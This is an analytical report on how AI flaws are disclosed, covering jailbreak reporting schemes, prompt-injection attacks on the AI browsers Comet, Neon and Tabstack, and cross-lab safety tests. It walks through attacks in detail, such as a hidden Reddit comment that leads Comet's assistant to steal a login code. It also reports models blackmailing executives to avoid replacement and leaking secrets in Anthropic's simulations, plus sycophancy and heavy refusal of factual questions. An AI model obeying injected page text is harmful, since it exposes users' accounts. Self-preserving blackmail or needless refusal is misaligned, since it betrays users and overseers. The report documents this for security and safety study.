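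Finders outside these programs may get no answer. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety organization MATS, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

### A standard report and somewhere to send it

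*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a 2025 proposal with 34 authors. Under the proposal, every finder would fill out the same AI Flaw Report, which identifies the system and the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and names the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. For harmful outputs, the finder should also report how often relevant prompts produce them, the most obvious omission from VU#667211.

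A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass each one to everyone who might help fix the flaw, including training data suppliers, developers, and the sites that distribute models. It would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. The proposal also covers problems outside security, such as bad mental health advice, and calls for developers to protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

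CERT/CC already does part of this work, so the case for a new center depends on what CERT/CC misses. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of CERT/CC and similar bodies than software security experts were. CERT/CC's form also covers only vulnerabilities, which excludes many of the harms the proposal addresses.

Several of the same researchers have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, and released it on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimated that telling a dozen organizations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling out forms. FLARE-AI replaces this with one form, which works as follows:

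1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, where merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, the tool refers the finder to the authorities and does not take the report.
2. The finder fills in six required fields and as many as 30 in all. The earlier answers determine which questions appear.
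3. The tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases to notify, based on the affected model, and the finder chooses among them.
4. The tool produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. Finders can also download it and send it themselves.

CERT/CC is one possible recipient of a report. Its experts and McIlvenny's team would review the report and, if it seemed warranted, contact every affected company. McIlvenny said they could also issue CVE numbers for AI flaws, although VU#667211 lists none.

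The paper describes sending a report to a selection from dozens of organizations, but the launch announcement calls the tool a demo and says only a few organizations receive reports through it. The researchers improved the form by having security specialists use it to refile flaws they had found earlier. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Even a perfect form would only ensure that reports reach companies. For VU#667211, CERT/CC reached six companies that had not given it a statement when it published the note.

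### A clearinghouse that grades and pays

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would put more pressure on developers to respond. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade their severity against a standard written with the labs' input. Outside specialists would judge whether dangerous-looking answers were actually dangerous. The clearinghouse would then tell all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs a limited period to fix the problem.

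After that period, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the labs. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the developer took to fix them. Anyone could then see if one company had fixed a jailbreak in a week while another had ignored it for months.

Each lab now grades reports about its own models, often by rules it doesn't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs have a reason to play down severity, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. An independent grader would remove that conflict but could create another, since the labs would help write the standard and pay the bounties. Gleave also has an interest of his own, because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might expect work from a clearinghouse that hired outside specialists.

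Labs may have a legal reason not to join a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help someone prove negligence in court. A clearinghouse would create dated records of this kind. This could push a lab to fix a jailbreak quickly after receiving a report, or to refuse to receive reports at all, which a voluntary system could not easily prevent.

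### 0DIN and the sale of early access

Mozilla already runs a service that does some of what a clearinghouse would do. 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) pays outsiders who report flaws in other companies' models and applications. Bounties run from $500 for minor flaws to $15,000 for severe ones. A finder can first send a summary and the names of the affected models, and 0DIN replies within three business days with a likely price. It aims to check the full report within two weeks. Once it has a contract with the finder, it sends the developer an overview, and the developer can ask for the complete report.

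0DIN gives developers up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw in an application, but it sets no deadline for publishing a flaw in a model. It publishes a model flaw only when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer matters for mainstream models, and the finder has to keep it secret until then. This avoids publicizing a jailbreak that still works, but a jailbreak that nobody fixes could stay secret indefinitely, much like those under the labs' nondisclosure agreements.

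Mozilla sells access to attacks from the bounty program before the public knows about them. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* advertises a paid product with nearly 500 "pre-disclosure probes", automated tests that use these attacks. 0DIN also runs a subscription service, the *Jailbreak Feed*, where free users see general information about each report and only paying customers see the prompts and the models' answers.

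Mozilla can argue that its customers are defenders who need to test their own chatbots, and that their money pays the finders. It has also released its testing software for free, with 179 probes from the community and six from the bounty program. But selling early access gives Mozilla a reason to publish late, because that access has no value once the findings are public. One low-severity jailbreak of models from Cohere and OpenAI appeared on 0DIN (2025) 140 days after its listed disclosure date, nearly three times as long as the longest notice in CERT/CC's case. One report isn't enough to tell whether 0DIN delayed publication to allow time for a fix or to benefit its subscribers.

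Some of 0DIN's reports lead to fixes or are published after them. SecurityWeek could not reproduce a ChatGPT jailbreak that 0DIN had published, which suggested that OpenAI had already blocked it.

### Leaks and costs

Each additional recipient makes a report more likely to leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it before publication. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With 100, a plausible number of paying subscribers, it is about 63%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a coordinator should first tell the people who can fix a flaw, and only later those who just want to know about it.

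Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports on its own servers, but a clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks and tracked repairs would have to store reports. They also worry that small developers will struggle to connect to a system designed around machine-readable reports.

Secrecy isn't entirely safe either, because other people may find the same trick. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* includes a jailbreak in which the user asks what to avoid so as not to commit a crime, and the model's answer reveals how to commit it. This closely resembles Liddle's jailbreak, and 0DIN also rated it low.

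Coordination also needs funding. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April on a proposal to cut the annual budget of CISA, CERT/CC's sponsor, from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, and to move money away from programs that depend heavily on coordination. The workload, meanwhile, is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* gave a forecast of 50,000 to 70,000 new CVEs for 2026. With that many software flaws to handle, CERT/CC may not spend much time on jailbreaks it considers low in severity.

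### What exists today

Only parts of the clearinghouse existed when Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for it in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, though the public doesn't know how much. Anthropic had also opened a program for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking, which requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets finders warn other developers. The program pays nothing and covers only one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

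The US government also has a clearinghouse, but for flaws in ordinary software. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. The order's description of the clearinghouse's duties does not mention jailbreaks. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but expected it to help organizations decide what to patch first.

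## Brave and SquareX report on Perplexity's browser

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released a browser called Comet in July 2025. Comet's built-in assistant can open pages, click and type for the user. Two companies published security findings about Comet that year, and both reported them directly to Perplexity rather than through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In August, Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed how a comment on a public website could let an attacker take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. In November, SquareX, which sells browser security products, reported that Comet contained a hidden way to run programs on the user's computer. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave on a fix, but it called SquareX's report fake.

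### How a web page could give Comet orders

Comet users could click a button to have the assistant summarize the current page. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Brave employees Chaikin and Sahib, reported that Comet then sent part of the page's text to its language model together with the user's request, without distinguishing between them. This left Comet open to indirect prompt injection by anyone who could put text on a page.

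Browsers normally keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two pages have the same origin only if their addresses share the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin cannot read data from a page with another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank account page open in the next.

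The rule applies only to scripts, so a user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An AI agent can do the same automatically, because it keeps the text of a page it has read in its history and can write it into the next page. The browser doesn't block this because no script crosses the boundary. Instructions hidden on a page can therefore get the agent to fetch data that a malicious script on the same page could not reach.

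### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

Brave demonstrated the attack in a video:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts instructions to the assistant behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A Comet user who is logged in to Gmail opens the Reddit post and clicks the summary button.
3. The assistant reads the hidden instructions along with the rest of the page. It goes to the user's Perplexity account page and finds their email address.
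4. It starts a new login with that address, using a variant of Perplexity's web address to which the existing login does not apply. Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
5. The assistant opens Gmail and reads the code.
6. It replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code, and the attacker uses them to take over the account.

The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and the attacker did not have to control Reddit or break into Gmail. The same method might have reached a bank account or a company's internal systems if the user was logged in to them.

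The video shows that the attack was possible, but Chaikin and Sahib do not report how many attempts they made. This omission matters less here than it would in a comparison of chatbots, because many people may read a popular Reddit post and an attacker could profit from a method that worked only occasionally.

### Twenty-six days from report to publication

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix on July 27, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On August 11, Brave gave one week's notice of publication. Its tests on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Brave published on August 20, 26 days after its first report.

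Some press accounts date Brave's first report to August 11, confusing it with the publication notice. This error makes Brave's disclosure window look like nine days. PPC Land wrote that Brave first reported the problem on August 20, which would mean Perplexity got no warning.

Twenty-six days is much shorter than Project Zero's 90, but Brave published because it believed the flaw was fixed, which is a better reason than an expired deadline. After publishing, Brave tested Comet further, found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again. Brave added this to its post by August 25, when the programmer Simon Willison mentioned the update on his blog. Brave had already seen one fix fail in July, so it had good reason to test the second more thoroughly before publishing the attack.

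According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed", and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. Brave's timeline supports the claim that the companies worked together, but Brave never added an entry confirming a complete fix.

Perplexity knew about the danger before Comet came out. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack the browser in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that could send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Sixteen days after the launch, Brave reported an attack that also began with a request for a summary and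 read the user's Gmail.

One of the auditors' results suggests why such repairs are hard to check. They accidentally misspelled several words in a fake system warning, and the assistant followed it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fake. If a few typos can determine whether an attack works, blocking only the finder's exact wording is not enough.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's content before sending them to the model. Willison (2025) replied in *Agentic Browser Security*, "If only it were that easy!" He explained that the model receives both as one stream of text, and that nobody had found a convincing way to make it treat them differently. Brave's other suggestions are stronger because they do not depend on the model telling the two apart. Brave recommended that browsers ask the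 user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email, and keep the assistant out of logged-in accounts during ordinary browsing.

### The October findings

Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 21, 2025) described a second way to attack Comet. Users could take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Brave hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on yellow, which a person could hardly see. Comet extracted the text from the image and passed it to the model with the user's question. A filter that checked only a web page's text would have missed the instructions.

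Brave had reported this to Perplexity on October 1 and sent notice the next day that it would publish, so Perplexity had 20 days before publication. The timeline lists no reply or fix. This publication is harder to defend than the one in August, when Brave thought users were safe. Comet's audience had also grown, because Perplexity had made the browser free for everyone on October 2.

The same post covered Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou partly resisted hidden text but trusted visible text, and it sent a page to its model as soon as the user asked the assistant to go there, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary. Brave told Fellou on August 20, 62 days before publishing, and again recorded no reply or fix. Brave did not explain why it gave Fellou three times as long as Perplexity. It also withheld a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request.

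Brave now described prompt injection as "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". It had named only Comet in the title of its August post, though that post also covered the risk to AI browsers in general. In an October 22 post, Perplexity's security team agreed that malicious prompt injection was an industry-wide problem and called it unsolved.

Later tests support this. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested Comet with three models on imitation websites. In each run, the assistant first handled private data on one site, then visited another where an attacker had planted instructions. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Comet copied the private data to the second site in 92 of 150 runs. When the second site was an imitation of Google Forms, Comet did so in at least 28 of 30 runs with each model. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also leaked the data to the imitation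 forms in 29 of 30 runs.

### Whether Brave tested its own assistant

Brave disclosed its competing interest at the start of its August post. It explained that it was teaching its own assistant, Leo, to browse for the user, and that it had examined Comet and other products to compare them with its own. But neither that post nor the October ones include results of the same attacks on Leo. Willison thought there was "an element" of people in glass houses throwing stones, since he expected that nobody could build such an assistant safely.

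In August, Brave could fairly have answered that its agent was unfinished. That answer no longer held once Brave released the agent, called AI browsing, to early testers. Brave described its defenses in detail. The agent works in a separate browser profile, without the cookies and logins from the user's normal one. A second model, which does not directly see the web page, checks whether the agent's planned actions match the user's request. Users have to turn the feature on themselves, and Brave doubled its usual bug bounty for security flaws in it.

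The separate profile would probably have stopped the Reddit attack, because the agent would not have found a logged-in Gmail account to read. It would not help users who logged in to Gmail inside that profile, which they would have to do if they wanted the agent to handle email. Brave acknowledged that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk, but did not report how often its own attacks got past them.

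Tests by outsiders only partly fill this gap. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* covered seven products, including Comet and Leo, in January and February 2026. The university announced that four of them, including Comet but not Leo, opened ways around the same-origin policy. However, the researchers used the latest stable versions, so they probably tested Leo without AI browsing. Brave first offered that feature in Nightly, its test version, and did not note until May that it had moved to all release channels.

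In November 2026, Zendel, Levy and colleagues reported in *Voluntary Servitude* that when they planted fake reviews on a test page, Brave's assistant recommended the attacker's business in all 20 trials, compared with 60% for Comet. Recommending the wrong business is a much milder failure than giving away a login code, but the result counts against the assumption that Brave's assistant is harder to manipulate than Comet.

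The reports brought Brave a lot of attention. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's website, lists ten articles and blog posts about the work and states that it "shaped the conversation in 2025". The page also credits Brave with influencing OpenAI, which adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. The publicity was valuable to a small browser maker about to enter the same market. The work was also useful, because the flaws were real and other companies could learn from them.

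### SquareX and the hidden interface

SquareX published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* on November 19, 2025. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Comet had an MCP-based interface that could run commands on the user's computer. It also had two built-in extensions, one for analytics and one for the assistant's actions, which were missing from the browser's list of extensions and could not be turned off by users. The extension for the assistant's actions could use the interface.

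An ordinary browser does not let a website start programs on a computer. In a comparison quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), SquareX said that traditional browsers require special registration and the user's consent for access to the local system.

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes the demonstration, in which the researchers installed a malicious extension that posed as Comet's analytics extension. The malicious extension inserted a script into a Perplexity web page, the page passed a command to the assistant's extension, and that extension used the interface to run ransomware. As in PromptArmor's attack on IBM's Bob, the attacker's program ran on the user's own machine.

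SquareX reported this to Perplexity on November 4 and published 15 days later. It said Perplexity had not answered. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said that SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document, "with no context, and no access". He said Perplexity had asked for access and never heard back. The coverage doesn't include the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether SquareX ignored the request or never saw it.

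SquareX had a commercial interest. Its page has the line "Secure Your AI Browser with SquareX Today" above the explanation of the attack and, below the explanation, a description of an extension that adds protection to any browser. The title also refers to "AI Browsers", although SquareX had found the interface only in Comet.

### Realism, consent and the silent update

Perplexity's best argument was that the demonstration was unrealistic. In the video, a person turned on developer mode, a setting meant for programmers, and loaded the malicious extension by hand. Perplexity called the scenario "contrived" in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, and said the risk, if there was any, was that someone might trick a person into installing malware.

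SquareX accepted the facts but not the conclusion. Nishant Sharma, its head of security research, told Help Net Security in *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that the fake extension was just one way to reach the interface. He said the researchers chose it because it let them show the danger without compromising Perplexity. He thought a real attacker would more likely use cross-site scripting, in which a flaw in a website lets an outsider run a script there, or intercept the user's network traffic, either of which would require less from the victim.

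SquareX did not demonstrate either of these. Both extensions could communicate only with Perplexity's own sites, so an outside attacker would first have had to compromise one of those sites or the connection to it. Sharma was right about the consequences, though. A scripting flaw on Perplexity's site might expose a user's Perplexity account in an ordinary browser, but in Comet it could have given the attacker control of the whole computer. SquareX had found a feature that would make some other flaw much more serious, but its ransomware video made this look like a complete attack.

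The two companies contradicted each other about user consent. Perplexity said users install local tools themselves, specify exactly what command to run and confirm any further commands. It called SquareX's claim to the contrary "categorically false". Sharma answered that his team had not installed any such tool or seen a request for permission, and that the attack worked on every copy of Comet for Mac and Windows without extra configuration. SquareX said three outside researchers had replicated the attack, though TechRadar's article does not name them.

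Both accounts could be true. Perplexity described what happens when a user sets up a local tool in the normal way, whereas SquareX's extension sent its command by another route. If Comet asked for consent only in the normal setup, the interface would have accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. That would be a real flaw, and Perplexity's description does not rule it out.

After SquareX published, Perplexity changed Comet without announcing it, and the demonstration began to return a message that the local feature was not enabled. SquareX treated this as a fix. Perplexity acknowledged the change but said it was made out of an "abundance of caution", because the publicity would encourage people to try their own attacks. The update shows that the interface existed and that Perplexity could disable it within hours or days. A careful company might disable a powerful feature whichever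 side was right about the risk, so the update does not settle that dispute.

The record supports SquareX's claim that Comet could run local commands through extensions that users could not see or disable. It also supports Perplexity's objection to the demonstration, because SquareX never showed how a stranger could use the interface against someone who had not loaded a malicious extension. SquareX said there was no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface, and Perplexity said it knew of no attacks on Comet users.

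### What made Brave's report easier to settle

Brave gave Perplexity an attack that started with an ordinary Reddit comment and ended with a stolen code. Both companies could rerun the attack after Perplexity changed Comet, and Brave did so in July and found that the fix was incomplete. They had little to dispute except whether the latest fix had worked.

Other people could also repeat SquareX's demonstration, but only from the point where the malicious extension was already in place, so repeating it could not settle the dispute over how an attacker would get that far. SquareX could have avoided much of the quarrel by describing its finding as an excessive permission and stating plainly what an attacker would need first. It could also have pasted the report into the message instead of linking to a document, and confirmed before publishing that Perplexity had received it.

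Brave reported a flaw in Opera Neon on October 14, 2025, and planned to publish a week later. Hidden text on a page could make Neon's assistant fetch the user's email address from their Opera account and send it to an attacker. According to Opera, the report included a detailed demonstration but lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, so the intake system rejected it as a placeholder. Staff found it during a routine check on October 20, asked Brave to wait, and had a fix running about 11 hours later. Chaikin and Sahib confirm in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that Opera had closed the report by mistake and that they delayed publication until they had checked the fix.

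Opera and Brave still judged the flaw differently. Opera could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time and rated the risk as low, partly because the user had to visit a particular page and ask the right question. But if 1,000 people did so, a 10% success rate would give the attacker about 100 email addresses. Neon was still in early access and had few users, which was a better reason to rate the risk as low.

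Perplexity handled reports unevenly. PPC Land reported that another security company, LayerX, told Perplexity in August 2025 about links that could make Comet send a user's email and calendar data to an attacker. Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable. In October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links. According to an update to the post, Perplexity raised the flaw's classification after ActiveFence published. The University of Washington researchers said in 2026 that Perplexity had declined their report too. SquareX may have sent its findings badly, but a finder could reasonably doubt that Perplexity would have answered a better report seriously.

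Brave's later disclosure to Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, went much more smoothly. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes an attack on Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents use the web. Brave reported the attack on May 13, 2026. Mozilla confirmed it the next day and on June 1 deployed a fix that Brave verified. Brave then showed Mozilla the relevant part of its post before publishing, and Mozilla confirmed it was accurate.

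Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* gives the same dates and thanks Brave for its "clean, professional coordination". Mozilla also explained that Tabstack now blocks the agent from submitting forms that contain text it filled in without a person's approval, whatever instructions it has read on the page. The model can still follow a hidden instruction, but Tabstack should stop the data from leaving.

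## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models by agreement

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other test its models for harmful behavior, whereas Brave did not need Perplexity's agreement to attack Comet. OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on the same day, August 27.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published tests of models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek without any such exchange. The exchange with OpenAI gave the testers somewhat better access than Anthropic had for those earlier tests, and it produced two fairly candid reports. But either company could still end the cooperation, and a second exchange they negotiated in 2026 reportedly fell through.

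### Which models and how much access

In June and early July, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All six models were already on the market. Each company used tests it had developed for its own work, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had adjusted its tests only minimally.

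Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters. With a filter on, a tester who gets no answer may not know whether the model refused or the filter blocked it. Relaxing the filters makes the effects of the model's training easier to see, but the results overstate what a customer could get from the finished product. OpenAI otherwise used Claude through the public API, the interface available to any paying programmer.

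OpenAI's report does not state whether either company could correct or object to the other's draft. OpenAI must have seen Anthropic's findings before August 27, because its report responds to them, but readers can't tell whether anything changed as a result.

### Misuse and sycophancy

Anthropic put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, according to VentureBeat. It was looking for behavior that ordinary pre-release testing might miss.

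According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model was egregiously misaligned, or badly out of line with what its developer intended, and OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's other three models did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in how readily they helped with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that those three gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things.

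IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that the models had "Helped Plan Terror Attacks", but the requests were simulated, and in the misuse tests a system message encouraged the model to comply. As with Skeleton Key on GPT-4, the weakness matters mostly where an attacker can write the system message.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user even when the user is wrong or in danger. Its own Claude models were more cautious about misuse but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic published these results and o3's lead over Opus 4, which a company that wanted only to embarrass a rival would have left out.

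OpenAI replied that Anthropic's misuse findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5 had improved on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports, so the results were already out of date for many ChatGPT users when the reports were published. OpenAI's report includes no results from Anthropic's tests on GPT-5.

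### Jailbreaks and a grader that misread refusals

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, giving roughly 1,200 prompts per model. Another program graded the responses, and each model's score depended on the most harmful tenth of its answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the rest. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

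OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's deficit. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable excuse for turning away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for telling him to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. Without the manual check, OpenAI would have published a misleading result that favored its own models.

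Some of the difference was real. Claude was most vulnerable when a user rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past, and o3 resisted this better. In one of OpenAI's examples, both Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism historically, listing segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience. OpenAI counted this as a failure, but it is a weak example of harm because much of the answer would fit in a school history book.

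In another test, OpenAI's researchers told each model to tutor a student in math without giving away answers, then tried to talk it into revealing them. The models easily resisted silly pretexts, such as a prize for being tutor of the month. The most effective prompt was a calm request from someone posing as a fellow tutor, which worked on all but one of the models. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning, so reasoning does not always make a model harder to manipulate.

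Claude did best in tests of whether a user could override the system message. The two Claude models and o3 all had perfect scores at protecting a password. Claude slightly outperformed o3 when a user repeatedly asked for something the system message prohibited.

### Refusing to answer or making something up

OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. Claude refused to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's models nearly always attempted the short factual questions, so they gave more correct answers but also many more false ones.

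A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show how often a model answers correctly, because a model that refuses every question never makes anything up. Claude Opus 4 refused 62% of music questions and was right on half of those it answered, or 19 out of every 100 questions asked. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 81% and was right on a quarter of the rest, or about 5 out of 100.

OpenAI took the Claude models' refusals as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty. But it found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. If the Claude models had known as much as o3 and refused mainly the questions they would have got wrong, their ratio should have been higher than o3's. So either they knew less than o3 or they often refused questions they would have answered correctly.

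The test matters less for a product that can search the web. OpenAI noted that all the models did extremely well on such questions with browsing on.

### Which side the tests favored

A company's tests can be unfair to its own models as well as its competitor's. Testers often change a scenario until a particular model fails. That model will then tend to look worse than one they never tried to break.

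| OpenAI's test | How OpenAI designed it | Which models this probably favored |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user messages | Human testers found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models | Claude |
| Short factual questions | The questions were meant to be hard for ChatGPT | Claude |
| Scheming | Almost all the scenarios came from attacks on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | Claude |
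| Disguised harmful requests | The questions covered what OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the grader often misread Claude | OpenAI's |
| Math tutor | OpenAI left out its developer message, an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks | Claude |

OpenAI disclosed all of these choices and acknowledged that it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and was not attempting an exact comparison. The last choice had a large effect on GPT-4.1, which scored above 0.75 on the tutor test when OpenAI added the developer message. For the test without the message, OpenAI said only that GPT-4.1 was weaker than the reasoning models.

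In the scheming test, OpenAI checked whether models would take a forbidden action or lie about it afterward. One scenario tested whether a model given an impossible programming task would claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had designed the scenarios to catch its own models. This might mean that Claude would have looked worse on neutral scenarios, or that such failures carry over easily from one model to another.

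Anthropic acknowledged that designing these scenarios involves so many choices that no single research team can explore all the useful ones. That is a good reason to exchange tests, and also a reason not to treat either company's results as a ranking.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On August 1, after the testing but before publication, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's general access to Claude's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products.

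OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety, according to The Decoder. The safety comparisons included requests about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI called such testing "industry standard" and the decision "disappointing", The American Bazaar reported.

Anthropic said that it would still allow OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". This exception is hard to apply. OpenAI could use a test of how Claude handles questions about self-harm to warn the public, to improve GPT-5, or both. The coding comparisons would ordinarily count as benchmarking, but they would also be useful to an engineer building a rival product. In practice Anthropic decides which uses qualify, so a competitor that depends on the exception has to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

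Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the exchange, according to Briefly. The reports still came out on the same day, which supports the companies' account. But OpenAI had already finished its tests when Anthropic acted. If Anthropic had acted in June, OpenAI would have needed the exception to complete them.

### Sixteen models without an exchange

Bad publicity about one of Anthropic's own models led to the company's *Agentic Misalignment*, published on June 20, 2025. In May, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to avoid being shut down. It then tested 16 models, seven of them its own, in similar scenarios to see whether others would do the same.

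In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Its instructions were to promote American interests. It then read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that did not share this goal. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 80% is about 71% to 87%, so the last three models' rates are statistically indistinguishable.

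Anthropic named every model. A chart near the top of its post shows five of them, all with rates of 79% or more. The full chart, much further down, includes GPT-4o at 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 at 10%, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 9% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at zero. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said that all the leading models behaved similarly, which fits 12 of the 16 reasonably well but not those four.

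The order of the models also changed with the scenario:

| Model | Blackmail, with a replacement threat and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with a replacement threat only | Leaking secrets, with conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 looks much safer than Claude Opus 4 in the second column of results and much more dangerous in the third. Anthropic published all three columns, though it could have supported very different conclusions about its competitor by publishing only one.

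The study's strongest feature is its control condition, in which Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict over goals. In that condition, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama, once in 100 runs. The models were therefore responding to the pressure in the scenario rather than misusing every secret they came across.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was widespread, and the headline of Zeff (2025), *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, conveyed that message. However, the researchers had developed the scenarios by repeatedly changing the prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often. This probably made Claude look worse than its competitors, and Anthropic noted that it had not searched for scenarios in which other models were especially likely to misbehave.

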